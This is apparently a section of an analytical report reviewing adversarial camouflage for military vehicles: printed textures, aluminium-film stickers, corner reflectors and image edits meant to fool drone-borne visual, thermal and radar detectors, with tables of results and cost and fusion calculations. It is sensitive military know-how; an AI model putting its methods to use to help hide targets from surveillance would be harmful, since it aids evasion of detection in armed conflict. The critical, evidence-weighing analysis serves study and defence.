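A pattern made for one apparent size is less effective at another. When Adhikari and colleagues pasted the larger of their two aircraft patches at half its intended width, the detector scored 70, whereas a patch optimised for the smaller size had reduced the score to 38. Most published textures have a similar limitation because their designers worked at short range. The test cameras were no more than 15 metres away for ACTIVE, 20 for R-PGA, 35 for TACO and 40 for Liu and colleagues' texture.

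Zooming in would make the texture visible again. With a 6-degree view, the same camera would show the seven-metre vehicle at 1,000 metres as 128 pixels long, but each frame would include less than a hundredth of the area that the wide view covers. A drone may therefore search with a wide view and zoom in on anything suspicious. The texture would then be too blurred to help during the search, when concealment matters most, and would become sharp only after something else had drawn attention to the vehicle.

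### Thirty frames a second

Zhang and colleagues also argue that video defeats such patterns. They calculate that, at 30 frames a second, a detector that misses the target in 99% of frames would still detect it once every 3.3 seconds on average, assuming that errors in different frames are independent.

The assumption that successive hits and misses are independent is doubtful. In RAND's own footage they seem to come in runs, because success depended on altitude, which changes slowly. A simple test is to suppose that each hit or miss lasts for a fixed time before the next one is drawn at random.

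| Each hit or miss lasts | Average time between detections | Chance of no detection in 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 3.3 seconds | 5% |
| 10 frames | 33 seconds | 74% |
| 1 second | 100 seconds | 90% |
| 5 seconds | 500 seconds | 98% |

If the detector's results came in one-second runs, the vehicle would usually get through a ten-second pass undetected. But each detection would last for 30 consecutive frames, which is enough to start a tracker that needs six, while a single frame is not. Correlated errors therefore make detections rarer but more useful to the searcher.

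The larger problem is that no physical test has come close to a 99% miss rate on an unfamiliar detector. YOLOv3 missed ACTIVE's model car in about 91% of photographs, and YOLOv7 missed it in 51%. If each hit or miss lasted one second, the chance of ten seconds without a detection would be 40% against YOLOv3 and about 0.1% against YOLOv7. RAND's conclusion therefore holds at close range, even though its independence assumption is probably wrong. A drone hovering at an angle where the texture works well might miss the vehicle for much longer, but a circling drone will soon reach an angle where it works less well.

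### Patterns a crew could apply

Researchers who design textures in simulation often ignore the work of putting them on a vehicle. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues scored designs for production cost, ease of installation and effect on driving, adding or subtracting one point for each. FCA, DTA and ACTIVE each scored −1. Only one of the team's own textures scored the full +3. It used 15 cm squares and five fixed background colours, and it left the windows clear. These scores are the researchers' judgments, and no crews tried the designs.

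The +3 texture lowered average precision by 38 points in realistic renderings. Full coverage with the same squares and colours had lowered it by 49 points, and a random arrangement of them had lowered it by 18. Oddly, the design did worse, at 23 points, when the researchers allowed detail finer than the squares. The camera may preserve coarse blocks better, or the results may vary considerably from one optimisation to the next.

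In the simpler pictures the detectors had trained on, the +3 texture lowered average precision by only 2.5 points. The detectors were also weak. They had trained on computer-rendered cars and scored only 49 to 64 on real aerial photographs. An opponent would use versions trained on real photographs, which scored 80 to 96.

Patches are easier to apply than textures. Adhikari and colleagues tested several arrangements of patches on aerial images of aircraft. Two small patches lowered the score to 49, which was slightly less effective than a single patch of similar total area, which lowered it to 38. A patch on the ground beside the aircraft would be the easiest to lay, but it lowered the score only to 83, compared with 99 for random noise in the same place. The team had not tried a printed patch on a real aircraft.

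### Colour, dirt and cost

Optimisation tends to produce colours that paint and ink reproduce badly. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues found that their unrestricted textures, like other researchers' patches, tended towards the most saturated colours a screen can show. Simulating varied weather during optimisation moved many of the colours away from those extremes. To make its patches printable, RAND only kept their values within the range of a digital image, which doesn't guarantee that a printer can match them.

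A pattern can lose most of its effect when its colours are dull. When Adhikari and colleagues optimised their small patch to be less colourful, it lowered the detector's score by 17 points more than random noise did, compared with 56 points more for the colourful version. Dust would dull a pattern in a similar way, and might weaken it even more, because the designer would have optimised the pattern for its clean colours. None of the tests described here measured the effect of mud, scratches or months of sun.

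Stowed gear, like clear windows, reduces the area available for the pattern. The optimiser can allow for windows, but bedrolls, fuel cans and spare wheels would cover other parts of the pattern unpredictably and change from day to day.

Yeghiazaryan and colleagues put the price of a full-colour vinyl wrap for a car at $2,000 or more. At that price, wrapping 500 vehicles would cost at least $1 million, and probably far more for trucks, which have a larger surface. The army would pay again whenever it changed the pattern. Painted squares or stickers in five colours would be cheaper but slow to apply. A truck with 40 square metres of paintwork would need about 1,800, which would take ten hours at one every 20 seconds. A small team can put up the new American net in under half an hour, according to the Marine Corps' buying office, but has to do so at every stop.

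## Does the texture work in infrared and radar?

An adversarial texture printed in ordinary ink works mainly in visible light. At night it hardly shows in a thermal image, and it has almost no effect on a radar echo, which depends on a vehicle's shape and materials. Researchers have hidden cars from thermal detectors at close range, but they used aluminium film or boards warmed by the sun. For radar images taken from aircraft or satellites, all the evidence comes from simulation.

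### What a thermal camera records of a painted pattern

The designer of a texture chooses how much red, green and blue light each square reflects, but a thermal camera records emitted heat, which depends on temperature and emissivity. Suppose two paints of very different colours have emissivities of 0.93 and 0.95, and cover a truck at 310 K in surroundings at 290 K. Blackbody emission at those two temperatures differs by 122.6 W/m², so the contrast between the paints is 0.02 × 122.6, or 2.5 W/m². The contrast between the truck and the ground is more than 100 W/m², so the image shows a warm truck with almost no pattern on it. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) likewise states that hot or cold materials cannot directly reproduce visible textures in infrared.

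Sunlight complicates this, because dark colours absorb more of it and become warmer. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CDUPatch*, give a formula for the temperature that a coloured surface reaches:

T = (αG ÷ εσ + T₀⁴)^(1/4)

Here α is the share of sunlight the colour absorbs, G is the strength of the sunlight, ε is the emissivity, σ is the constant from the earlier thermal calculations and T₀ is the air temperature. Black absorbs about 90% of sunlight and white about 20%. With sunlight of 800 W/m², air at 20 °C and an emissivity of 0.9, the formula gives 110 °C for black and 47 °C for white. Both figures are much too high for a real panel because the formula leaves out wind and conduction, but black does get hotter than white in sunlight.

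At night G is zero, so both colours settle at the air temperature and the pattern disappears. The claim by Long and colleagues that solar radiation is always present, in sun or cloud, is true only by day. They also printed their colours on foam board, which insulates each patch from its neighbours. Paint on a thick steel hull would probably produce a weaker thermal pattern, because the metal stores heat and spreads it sideways.

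Near-infrared cameras record reflected light, so a pattern can survive in this band, but only where its pigments reflect near infrared differently. Under the US paint specification described earlier, black and brown both reflect little near infrared, while green reflects much more. A texture in army green, brown and black could therefore lose the borders between brown and black while its green squares appeared bright, and the detector would receive a different pattern from the one the designer optimised. A designer could measure the inks and optimise for both visible light and near infrared, but none of the texture studies described so far did so.

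### Using the sun to print a thermal pattern

Long and colleagues, some of them at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, used solar heating to attack both visible-light and thermal detectors with one adversarial patch. They photographed printed colour gradients with both kinds of camera and trained a small network to predict the thermal brightness of any colour. Because this network is differentiable, they could optimise the patch's colours to work in both bands.

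The table shows the percentage of detections that the patch suppressed when they pasted it digitally onto drone pictures of vehicles.

| Patch | YOLOv5, visible | YOLOv5, thermal | YOLOv8, visible | YOLOv8, thermal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised with the colour-to-heat network | 69.2 | 73.8 | 63.0 | 67.4 |
| Optimised without it | 41.3 | 20.7 | 38.5 | 23.3 |

The second row comes closest to testing a visible pattern in a daytime thermal image. The pattern still suppressed a fifth of detections, though plain-coloured boards suppressed 5 to 11%.

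Long and colleagues then fixed printed boards 1.2 metres wide to car roofs and filmed them with drones. The three patches they tested worked from 10 or 20 metres out to 90 or 100 metres, and the outer limit is about three times the height at which RAND's patches failed. They give these distances as limits and report no success rate for the flights. At longer range, the board would cover too few pixels for a thermal camera to resolve the pattern. With the thermal drone camera described earlier, it would span 19 pixels at 100 metres and two at a kilometre.

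### Aluminium film on real cars

Designs that work without the sun have to change the surface's temperature or emissivity. The first were meant to hide people: Chinese researchers built a board of small light bulbs, then clothing with insulating material arranged like a QR code. In *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, Wei, Yu and Huang (2023) attached pieces of thermal insulation and optimised their shape and position. They reported success rates above 90% against pedestrian and vehicle detectors, but the vehicle tests used model vehicles.

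Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) moved to full-size cars in *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers*. Their stickers are aluminium film 0.08 mm thick, with an emissivity of about 0.1, compared with about 0.8 for the car's surface. One kind of film allows only two brightness levels, so the optimisation changes the outlines and positions of five stickers rather than their colours. The software creates each outline by deforming a three-dimensional blob and taking its shadow. It then renders the stickers on a thermal model of the car, made from photographs taken with the engine running.

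The team filmed two Mercedes saloons in open and underground car parks and took 3,688 images from the footage. The table gives the percentage of cars that the Faster R-CNN detector missed.

| Stickers | Engine running | Engine off for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Random shapes | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Optimised shapes | 91.5 | 88.4 |

This physical test is better controlled than any done on the visible textures, because it includes an ordinary pattern in the same material. But it was done at street level, with the camera on a tripod one to two metres high, and the simulated distances ran from one to eight metres.

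In simulation, the stickers also worked on six detectors that Zhu and colleagues had not optimised against. On average, those detectors missed the bare car in 15% of pictures, the car with random stickers in 32% and the car with optimised stickers in 84%. YOLOv3 missed half the cars with random stickers, so on some detectors much of the effect comes simply from putting foil on the car. Zhu and colleagues also recreated the insulation design by Wei and colleagues on the same simulated car, and it did slightly worse against Faster R-CNN than random shapes did.

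### Signature management with an optimised layout

Low-emissivity film is already a camouflage material, and the stickers use it in much the same way as conventional camouflage. For a car body at 310 K in 290 K surroundings, the earlier relation gives a contrast with the ground of 0.8 × 122.6, or 98 W/m², for the bare parts and only 12 W/m² for the film. The film therefore nearly merges with the background and breaks up the warm silhouette, as disruptive paint does in visible light.

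The computer's contribution is choosing where to cut the foil. On the real cars, the shapes it chose outperformed random ones by about 85 percentage points. But an army would not place foil at random, so the useful comparisons would be with a thermal cover over the whole vehicle, or with the same area of foil placed by someone who understands camouflage. No published study has made either comparison.

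Foil has drawbacks that paint lacks. It is shiny in daylight unless covered. It would hardly change the radar echo from a steel door, which already reflects radar, but it would add a reflector to a canvas tarpaulin that had none.

### Backgrounds and switchable surfaces

A patch layout that works in front of trees may fail in front of buildings. *AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured this on people wearing patches of foil and insulating tape, mostly two to eight metres from the camera. The team, most of whom work at China's National University of Defense Technology, also built an array of 24 small panels whose emissivity changes by 0.32 when up to 2.5 volts is applied. The table gives success rates in percent.

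| Patch | Indoors | Open country | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foil, general pattern | 94.5 | 82.4 | 52.8 |
| Foil, pattern for open country | 93.3 | 91.2 | 31.0 |
| Foil, pattern for the city | 93.7 | 68.6 | 80.4 |
| Switchable array, country pattern | – | 82.4 | 41.7 |
| Switchable array, city pattern | – | 68.6 | 56.3 |

The country pattern lost two-thirds of its effect in the city. Switching the array to the matching pattern recovered about 14 points in each setting. The array did worse than foil, perhaps because it has fewer and coarser squares and a smaller range of emissivity. The paper's headline rate of about 91% for "dynamic" patches appears to come from the foil.

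These patches also transferred unevenly between detectors. In digital tests, the general pattern fooled YOLOv5 in 81% of cases but YOLOv8 in only 24%. Chen and colleagues add that their design works only in long-wave infrared, not in visible light or mid-wave infrared.

In *MEC-Patch*, Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026) tried to make a patch that works in both visible light and long-wave infrared by assembling it from about 20 industrial materials. The materials differ in colour and in emissivity, which ranges from roughly 0.15 for coated aluminium to 0.90 for ceramics. A genetic algorithm arranges them in the sectors of a dartboard pattern, which a workshop could cut and fit more easily than irregular shapes. In simulation, the patch hid vehicles from five detectors in 64 to 82% of cases when tested on drone pictures. Across snow, desert and city scenes, the rate was 54 to 59%.

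Huang and colleagues' thermal model probably overstates the effect. It calculates brightness as emissivity × σT⁴ and leaves out reflected heat. For materials with emissivities of 0.15 and 0.90 at 310 K, this gives a contrast of 393 W/m². Including reflected heat from 290 K surroundings reduces the contrast to 92 W/m². If the vehicle also cools to 290 K, the true contrast is zero, but the formula still gives 301 W/m². Some contrast would return under a cold sky, so the patch might work on a roof on a clear night but fail on a door under trees. Huang and colleagues argue that a vehicle's own emission dominates under typical driving conditions, when it is warmer than its surroundings, but a truck that has been parked for hours may not be.

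### TNO's test across sensors

None of those studies used real military vehicles at military range. In the TNO experiment described earlier, van Lier and colleagues did so, but they laid a faint pattern over the whole frame instead of painting the vehicles. The table shows how much each pattern reduced the detector's mean average precision, in percent.

| Pattern made for | Mid-wave infrared, day | Mid-wave infrared, night | Visible, day |
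|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-wave infrared, day | 97 | 39 | 29 |
| Mid-wave infrared, night | 42 | 87 | 18 |
| Visible, day | 7 | 2 | 75 |

The abstract gives a median reduction of more than 95% within one sensor. The daytime infrared results fit that figure, with a median of 97% across the seven test vehicles, but the medians are lower for infrared at night (89%) and visible light (78%).

The visible pattern had almost no effect outside its own band. The infrared patterns kept more of their effect in visible light, but the 18% in the table is only slightly more than a control achieved. When van Lier and colleagues shuffled the pixels of a daytime infrared pattern and applied it in its own band, it still lowered the score by 16%.

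A painted texture would face two difficulties that these overlays did not. The experimenters added the visible pattern to the infrared frames at full strength, but paint might not appear in those frames at all. The overlay also stayed the same size in pixels at every distance. A pattern made only from video at 1,500 metres lowered the score by 78 to 100% at other distances from 1,000 to 4,500 metres, but a pattern on a hull would shrink and blur as the vehicle got farther away.

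However, the figures are not a strict upper limit, because foil on a warm hull changes the image far more than the faint overlay did, and the detector differed as well as the band.

### Corner reflectors in radar images

A radar attack has to change what the vehicle reflects. Zhang and colleagues at RAND simulated this with corner reflectors, each made of three metal plates that meet at right angles and send a radar pulse back to its source. A reflector one foot (30 cm) wide can return as much energy as an object with a radar cross-section of 500 square metres. In a synthetic aperture radar image, it appears as a bright spot that can obscure things nearby.

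They trained a detector called RetinaNet on radar images of ten types of military vehicle, set into larger scenes, and added simulated reflectors.

| Test | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57 |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle | 32 |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57 |
| A reflector on each vehicle, after retraining | 56 |

The 25-point fall includes vehicles that the detector found but assigned to the wrong type, so it does not measure how many went undetected. Retraining the detector on pictures that included reflectors removed almost all of the effect.

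Another reason Zhang and colleagues consider reflectors a poor choice is that the bright spots attract attention, and simple software can find them without a neural network. They think transmitters that send false echoes could deceive people as well as software, so an army with such equipment would have no reason to try to deceive only the network.

Later work has improved the placement of reflectors, but only in simulation. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, state that nobody has demonstrated a physical attack on target recognition in synthetic aperture radar. Their own simulation addresses a weakness of earlier ones, which assumed that the side hiding the vehicle knew the radar's viewing direction. They optimised the position and tilt of reflectors on and near a vehicle for many directions at once. The table shows how often the classifier then misidentified the vehicle.

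| Reflectors | Knowledge of the radar's direction | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4, placed at random | None | 7.4% |
| 3, optimised | None | 40.7% |
| 4, optimised | None | 69.1% |
| 8, optimised | None | 82.2% |
| 1, optimised | Within 45 degrees | 47.3% |
| 1, optimised | Exact | 99.2% |

The gap between the first and third rows is evidence that the layout matters, as it did with the foil. But the classifier only identifies vehicles in pictures already centred on them, so even fooling it every time would not prevent detection. Lemeire and colleagues left out radar shadows and echoes that bounce between the reflectors and the hull. Reflectors in the calculated positions might block a hatch or a sight, and the crew would have to realign them if the vehicle moved relative to its background.

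Subtle changes may be less useful in radar. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) attributes this to the sparse information in radar images, which often forces an attacker to make larger and more visible changes than in photographs.

Physical attacks do exist for the short-range radar on driverless cars. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2023), in *TileMask*, covered 3D-printed blocks with metal-foil tiles, each 3 cm wide and tilted at its own angle. The tilt sets the strength of the echo:

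returned amplitude = k × transmitted amplitude × e^(−θ²/2s²)

Here θ is the angle between the tile's strongest reflection and the direction back to the radar, and k and s are constants that depend mainly on the tile's material and size. When θ equals s, the echo has 61% of its greatest amplitude, and when θ is twice s, it has 14%. The optimisation sets the tilts and the number and position of the blocks. Placing two blocks disguised as car signs on a parked vehicle hid it from the radar's neural network with a 93% success rate. Each block cost about $10. *MetaWave* (2023) describes cheap passive metamaterial tags that can also hide objects from millimetre-wave radar or create false ones.

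These results show that passive objects can defeat a radar network outside the laboratory. But a car's radar approaches along a road and scans one end of the vehicle, while an aircraft or satellite may scan it from any side.

### What fusion changes

An opponent can combine several sensors, a technique called fusion. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that adversarial attacks worked against only one kind of sensor and that systems with several would probably defeat them. Their example was a printed patch, which would not fool a radar.

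For a painted texture that is broadly right, but the benefit depends on how the system combines its detections. Suppose that separate detectors find a bare truck in 90% of cases with a visible camera, 80% with a thermal camera and 70% with radar. A texture cuts the first figure to 10% and leaves the others unchanged. If the sensors' errors are independent, the system reports the truck this often:

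| Rule for reporting | Bare truck | Textured truck |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor | 99% | 95% |
| At least two of the three | 90% | 60% |
| All three | 50% | 6% |

The first rule makes the texture nearly useless, but it also lets through every sensor's false alarms. Tightening the rule to reduce them makes the texture partly effective again.

Zhang and colleagues warn against simple majority voting because sensors can fail together. They cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. It carried a camera, radar and a laser scanner, and by their account two of the three failed to identify her correctly. In the last 5.6 seconds the software changed its classification of her at least six times, and each change erased the record of her path. They recommend that a fusion system keep a continuous track of each object, whatever label the sensors give it.

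Other systems feed all the sensors into one network, which learns how much to rely on each. In 2023, Cheng, Choi and colleagues used the camera alone to attack networks of this kind that combine a camera with a laser scanner (*Fusion is Not Enough*). A second sensor therefore doesn't guarantee protection if the network has learned to depend on the first.

*Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes one type of object that disturbs camera, laser scanner and radar at once. In a test with a real car, two small objects of this type kept a vehicle ahead continuously hidden. RAND's statement that attacks work against only one kind of sensor is therefore out of date, at least for driverless cars at short range.

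The patches for visible and thermal cameras target sensors closer to those a drone carries. Against YOLOv5, the patch by Long and colleagues suppressed 69% of visible detections and 74% of thermal ones. If the drone accepts a detection from either camera, the patch has to suppress both at once. That would happen in 51% of cases if the two cameras' missed detections were independent, and in 43% to 69% depending on how much they overlap.

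One sensor can also cue another. A bright cluster of reflectors in a radar image might stop the software from identifying the vehicle but, as Zhang and colleagues point out, could lead the opponent to send a camera for a closer look.

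## Does the texture give the vehicle away to people?

A vivid adversarial texture probably makes a vehicle easier for people to find, though nobody seems to have timed observers searching for a vehicle covered in one. Designers who want to deceive both people and software usually add penalties for unnatural colours. In one simulation, these penalties reduced the texture's effect on the detector by about 8%, but it is unclear how much they help against people.

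Restricting the optimiser to drab colours, to make the texture less visible to people, should leave the detector's score the same or raise it, because an unrestricted optimiser can already use drab colours wherever they lower the score. In overhead simulations by Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, limiting the texture to five background colours reduced its effect from 63 points to 48. Sun, Yao and colleagues write in *Differential Evolution based Dual Adversarial Camouflage* (2022) that people can still easily see most earlier textures.

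### Search time and conspicuity

The usual test of camouflage measures search time. An observer looks at a picture and presses a key when they find the target. The picture then disappears and the observer marks where the target was, which exposes wrong guesses. Because search times vary so much, Van der Burg and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that applied work should use at least 60 trials per condition.

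Measuring conspicuity requires fewer observers. The observer already knows where the target is, looks far to one side of it, and moves their gaze closer in steps until they can identify the target from the corner of their eye. The angle between gaze and target at that point is the conspicuity.

The area an observer can check in one glance grows with the square of the angle from the centre of gaze at which they can still identify the target. In the study by Van der Burg and colleagues, observers looking at a background of bushes and sand could identify a person in local colours from 5.3 degrees away and a person in city colours from 6.4 degrees. They could therefore check about 46% more of the scene per glance when looking for the person in city colours. They found that person in 0.67 seconds on average, compared with 0.88 seconds for the person in local colours.

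### TNO's comparison of people and a network

Van der Burg and colleagues tested whether a detector could replace these slow trials. They compared the performance of six observers with the confidence in the label "person" given by YOLOv4-tiny, a small, fast version of YOLO. In the main experiment, they pasted a man into photographs of a city and of bushy, sandy ground. His suit had either a single average colour or a fractal pattern, which has blotches of many sizes as natural scenes do. The suit's colours came from one of the two backgrounds.

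In a second experiment, the observers looked at 14 frames from a film of a man in Dutch woodland camouflage walking through a forest. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if two measures rank the pictures in the same order and −1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

| Measures compared | Pasted figures (64 pictures) | Filmed man (14 frames) |
|---|---|---|
| Network confidence and conspicuity | 0.76 | 0.58 |
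| Network confidence and search time | −0.65 | −0.30 (not significant) |
| Conspicuity and search time | −0.84 | −0.05 (not significant) |

The network was generally more confident about people whom the observers could identify from farther away and find faster. The search-time results for the film were weak, probably because the task was easy. Observers found the man in 0.5 to 0.75 seconds in every frame.

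Part of the agreement between people and networks may come from the figure's size rather than its camouflage. The pasted man appeared at various distances, and smaller figures are harder for both to find. A correlation among figures of equal size would be better evidence that people and networks respond to a suit in the same way.

The network's results differed most clearly from the human observers' at close range. In the city scene, one fractal suit in high-contrast bush and sand colours made the network less confident when the man was near than when he was far away. Van der Burg and colleagues suggest that the suit's dark blotches made parts of the body, such as an arm, appear to be missing. The network apparently needed most of a body to be visible, whereas people can recognise a person from a few parts. The observers found bush and sand colours easier to spot in the city than city colours.

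Matching the background therefore seems to work against both kinds of observer, which fits the earlier argument that lower contrast gives both less information. But the experiment included no adversarial patterns. An optimiser selects only for low network scores, and a pattern can get a low score without blending in, as the fractal suit does by breaking up a shape. The targets were also people rather than vehicles, and two of the six observers were among the study's authors.

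### Ratings of naturalness

Some designers have asked people to rate adversarial patterns rather than search for them. In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020), 130 people judged pictures one at a time. They called pictures with a standard adversarial patch natural and realistic 19% of the time, compared with 81% for pictures with patterns designed to imitate a natural style.

*Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (2021), the paper that introduced the DAS texture, reports a similar survey of 106 people about patterned cars. About 60% found the DAS texture natural-looking, compared with 40% for CAMOU. But the DAS pattern is shaped like a smile, according to Sun and colleagues, and a person may find a smiley face on a car door natural and still notice the car at once. DAS also hardly hid the car from YOLOv3 in the full simulator, so it is a poor example of a texture that deceives both people and detectors.

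### Adding camouflage to the optimisation

ACTIVE measures how much a more natural appearance weakens the attack. In simulation, the detector scored 93.0 in AP@0.5 on a bare car and 22.48 on a car with a texture optimised only to defeat it. Adding only the smoothness term lowered the score to 20.21, and adding only the background-colour term raised it to 24.34. With both terms, the score was 28.22.

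The two terms together reduced the texture's effect from 70.5 points to 64.8. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues' limit of five colours reduced the effect by a larger proportion, perhaps because it was a strict rule rather than a penalty that the optimiser could incur. ACTIVE's ablation includes only detector scores, so it doesn't show whether the extra terms made the car harder for people to find. Suryanto and colleagues compare the finished texture to graffiti and acknowledge that it is still abstract.

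Sun and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, start from the human observer instead. They first choose a texture that minimises the squared difference between the rendered object and pictures of the scene. They then optimise only some of the polygons against YOLOv3:

final texture = (1 − M) × scene-matching texture + M × adversarial texture

M is 1 on the polygons that change and 0 elsewhere. Further penalties keep the changed polygons smooth and close to their original colours. An evolutionary search chooses which polygons to change. It repeatedly combines and alters candidate sets, keeping those that hide the object best.

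Squared error is a crude substitute for human vision. If part of a hull appears against dark trees of brightness 0.2 in half the pictures and bright grass of 0.6 in the rest, a texture brightness of 0.4 gives the lowest error but matches neither background. Minimising the error over many views therefore pushes the texture towards an average colour. In the TNO study's bush and sand scene, observers could identify suits in a single average colour from 6.3 degrees away, but fractal suits from only 5.4 degrees.

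To optimise patches for pictures of army tanks, Kim, Yang and Oh (2023) of South Korea's Agency for Defense Development used measures that militaries already apply to camouflage. In *Camouflaged Adversarial Patch Attack on Object Detector*, they report that the patches look more natural than earlier ones and remain competitive against YOLOv5.

Another option is to use a palette of real camouflage colours. The Voronoi patterns described earlier do this, and *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* presents them as much closer to current camouflage practice. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea for clothing that a drone might film. One penalty keeps the colours near standard military greens, yellows and greys, and another keeps local contrast at a chosen level. In simulation, a pattern optimised on Faster R-CNN hid people from that detector in 93% of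 cases and from YOLOv8 in 66%.

Yan and colleagues say in their abstract that the clothing reduces human detection rates, but they report no trial with observers. Their evidence is a colour-similarity score, which rose from 64% to 75% when they added the penalties. They don't report how the penalties changed the success rate against detectors, so the trade-off between hiding from people and fooling detectors is unclear.

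### Editing the vehicle to match its scene

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, a March 2026 paper from a project funded by the US Army Research Laboratory, describes a generative model that can match a vehicle to its scene in two ways. It can copy the look of the vehicle's immediate surroundings, or of something common in that type of scene, such as a tree or a building. The researchers first trained the model on matching alone, then trained it further to lower a detector's confidence.

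This separates the effect of matching from the effect of optimisation. The table gives AP@0.5 for Faster R-CNN, the detector the researchers optimised against, on aerial pictures from New Zealand and everyday photographs from COCO.

| Pictures and what the vehicle matches | Unaltered | Matched only | Matched and optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial, surroundings | 98.3 | 92.4 | 18.3 |
| Aerial, common object | 98.3 | 77.2 | 27.5 |
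| Everyday, surroundings | 85.6 | 67.2 | 15.0 |
| Everyday, common object | 85.6 | 65.1 | 16.6 |

Matching lowered the score by 6 to 21 points, and optimisation lowered it by another 49 to 74. Matching vehicles to a common object had a larger effect in one test with another detector, ViTDet, lowering its score on aerial pictures from 97.8 to 52.9.

The edits also worked on systems the researchers had not optimised against. The next table averages the results of the two matching strategies. Its last column gives the percentage of pictures in which vision-language models recognised that a vehicle was present.

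| Pictures | Optimised against | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | Vision-language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial | Unaltered | 97.4 | 95.4 | 96.3 |
| Aerial | Faster R-CNN | 32.3 | 19.3 | 10.7 |
| Aerial | ViTDet | 38.6 | 25.2 | 11.3 |
| Everyday | Unaltered | 88.3 | 90.7 | 87.5 |
| Everyday | Faster R-CNN | 30.2 | 39.0 | 31.8 |
| Everyday | ViTDet | 34.4 | 39.6 | 33.0 |

These are strong black-box results, but unlike paint, the method makes a new edit for each picture and can change anything inside the vehicle's outline, including the windows and wheels. The vision-language models failed almost completely on aerial pictures, which may mean that some edits removed most of the visible evidence of a car.

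Without a 3D model, the method also can't keep the pattern consistent across a vehicle's sides. A vehicle that copied its immediate surroundings would need repainting at every stop, though matching a common object reduces that need. When the researchers pasted vehicles disguised this way into other scenes of the same type, the score was 38.2, compared with 99.5 for unaltered vehicles. But they used the same view of each vehicle, so the test didn't cover new angles.

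The 100% success rate in the projector test came from 15 pictures taken in a nearly dark room. The thresholds were also very strict, with a detection counting only above 0.948 confidence for an aerial-style model and above 0.806 for one in an everyday scene. Some models still scored up to about 0.55 or 0.71, so an operator using a threshold of 0.5 might have found a few of them.

In the paper's study with people, participants saw each vehicle already marked with a box and chose which of three edits best matched a reference area. They preferred the new method in 53% of cases when the reference was the surroundings and in 85% when it was a common object. Because the vehicles were already marked, this study did not test how hard they were to find either.

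### Detecting the pattern instead of the vehicle

A person is not the only observer who might notice an odd pattern. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, trained a detector to look for adversarial patches. The work came from the research arm of In-Q-Tel, a company that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. In the first test, Van Etten placed ten published patches on satellite pictures and scored the detector by F1, which combines precision and recall:

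F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The patch detector scored 0.999 out of 1, but it was tested on the same ten patches it had trained on. In *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, a shorter account of this test, Van Etten questions whether such patches are camouflage at all.

Van Etten made 24 patches to hide cars, vans, trucks and buses in drone pictures, and trained a patch detector on ten of them. The vehicle detector's average F1 was 0.55 without patches and 0.38 with them, while the patch detector scored 0.68. The patches were about 24% easier to detect than the vehicles were without them. Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were also easier to find.

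The patch detector averaged about 0.75 on the ten patches it had trained on and 0.64 on the other 14. Most of that gap came from two black-and-white patches, on which it scored 0.13 and 0.12. Van Etten suggests that it did poorly on them because the training patches were mostly colourful. A designer might therefore evade a patch detector for a time by using a style missing from its training data.

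It is uncertain how far these results apply to a texture that covers a whole vehicle. The sharp border between a patch and the plain paint around it may help a detector find the patch, and a full texture has no such border. But a full texture covers more pixels, and a repeated pattern gives the detector many copies of the same cue.

### When nobody looks at the raw image

A vivid pattern can still be useful against a drone that picks its own targets or an analyst who opens only flagged frames. The image-editing paper objects that people often take part in perception and decisions. For instance, a pilot who steers a drone by its video sees the truck even if the software doesn't detect it.

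The balance depends on how often people watch. In Dimitriu and colleagues' simulation, five detectors that their texture was not optimised against found an army truck in 74% of pictures with ordinary camouflage and 28% with the adversarial texture. Suppose that a person would find the camouflaged truck in 40% of passes and the vivid one in 90%, and that either a person or software watches each pass. If q is the share that people watch, the truck's chances of being found are:

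ordinary camouflage: 0.40q + 0.74(1 − q)

vivid texture: 0.90q + 0.28(1 − q)

The texture and conventional camouflage perform equally well when q, the share of passes that people watch, is 0.48, and the texture is the better choice below that. If distance or an unfamiliar detector reduces the texture's advantage against software to ten percentage points, the break-even share falls to 17%. Crews who paint their trucks in zebra stripes are betting that q is below the break-even share, but they usually don't know what q is.

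At long range, a vivid texture may stand out less to people because its squares blur into an average colour, but at that distance it has probably lost much of its effect on the detector too.

A second detector that looks for the texture itself would weaken the case for vivid textures, even when no person is watching. If it found the texture in 60% of pictures, independently of the vehicle detector, which finds the truck in 28%, the two together would find the truck in 71%, almost as often as in ordinary camouflage. The opponent would have to accept more false alarms. The texture detector might flag murals and shop signs in a town, but a forest contains few similar patterns.

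## How long does a pattern last once the opponent has seen it?

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian supply trucks painted with black-and-white stripes began to circulate on social media. In *Zebra Trucks*, a June 2026 report for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL), Chapple writes that the paint could hide the trucks from Ukrainian drones, but that AI experts expect any vivid pattern to stop working soon. Once an opponent notices such a pattern, retraining the drones' software probably takes days or weeks.

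### The striped trucks

*Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) identifies two designs on Ural and KAMAZ trucks, one with roughly straight stripes and one with leaf-like swirls. Both also cover the wheels and tyres, which most adversarial textures leave bare. Nothing published suggests that anyone optimised the designs against a detector, so they count as ordinary patterns.

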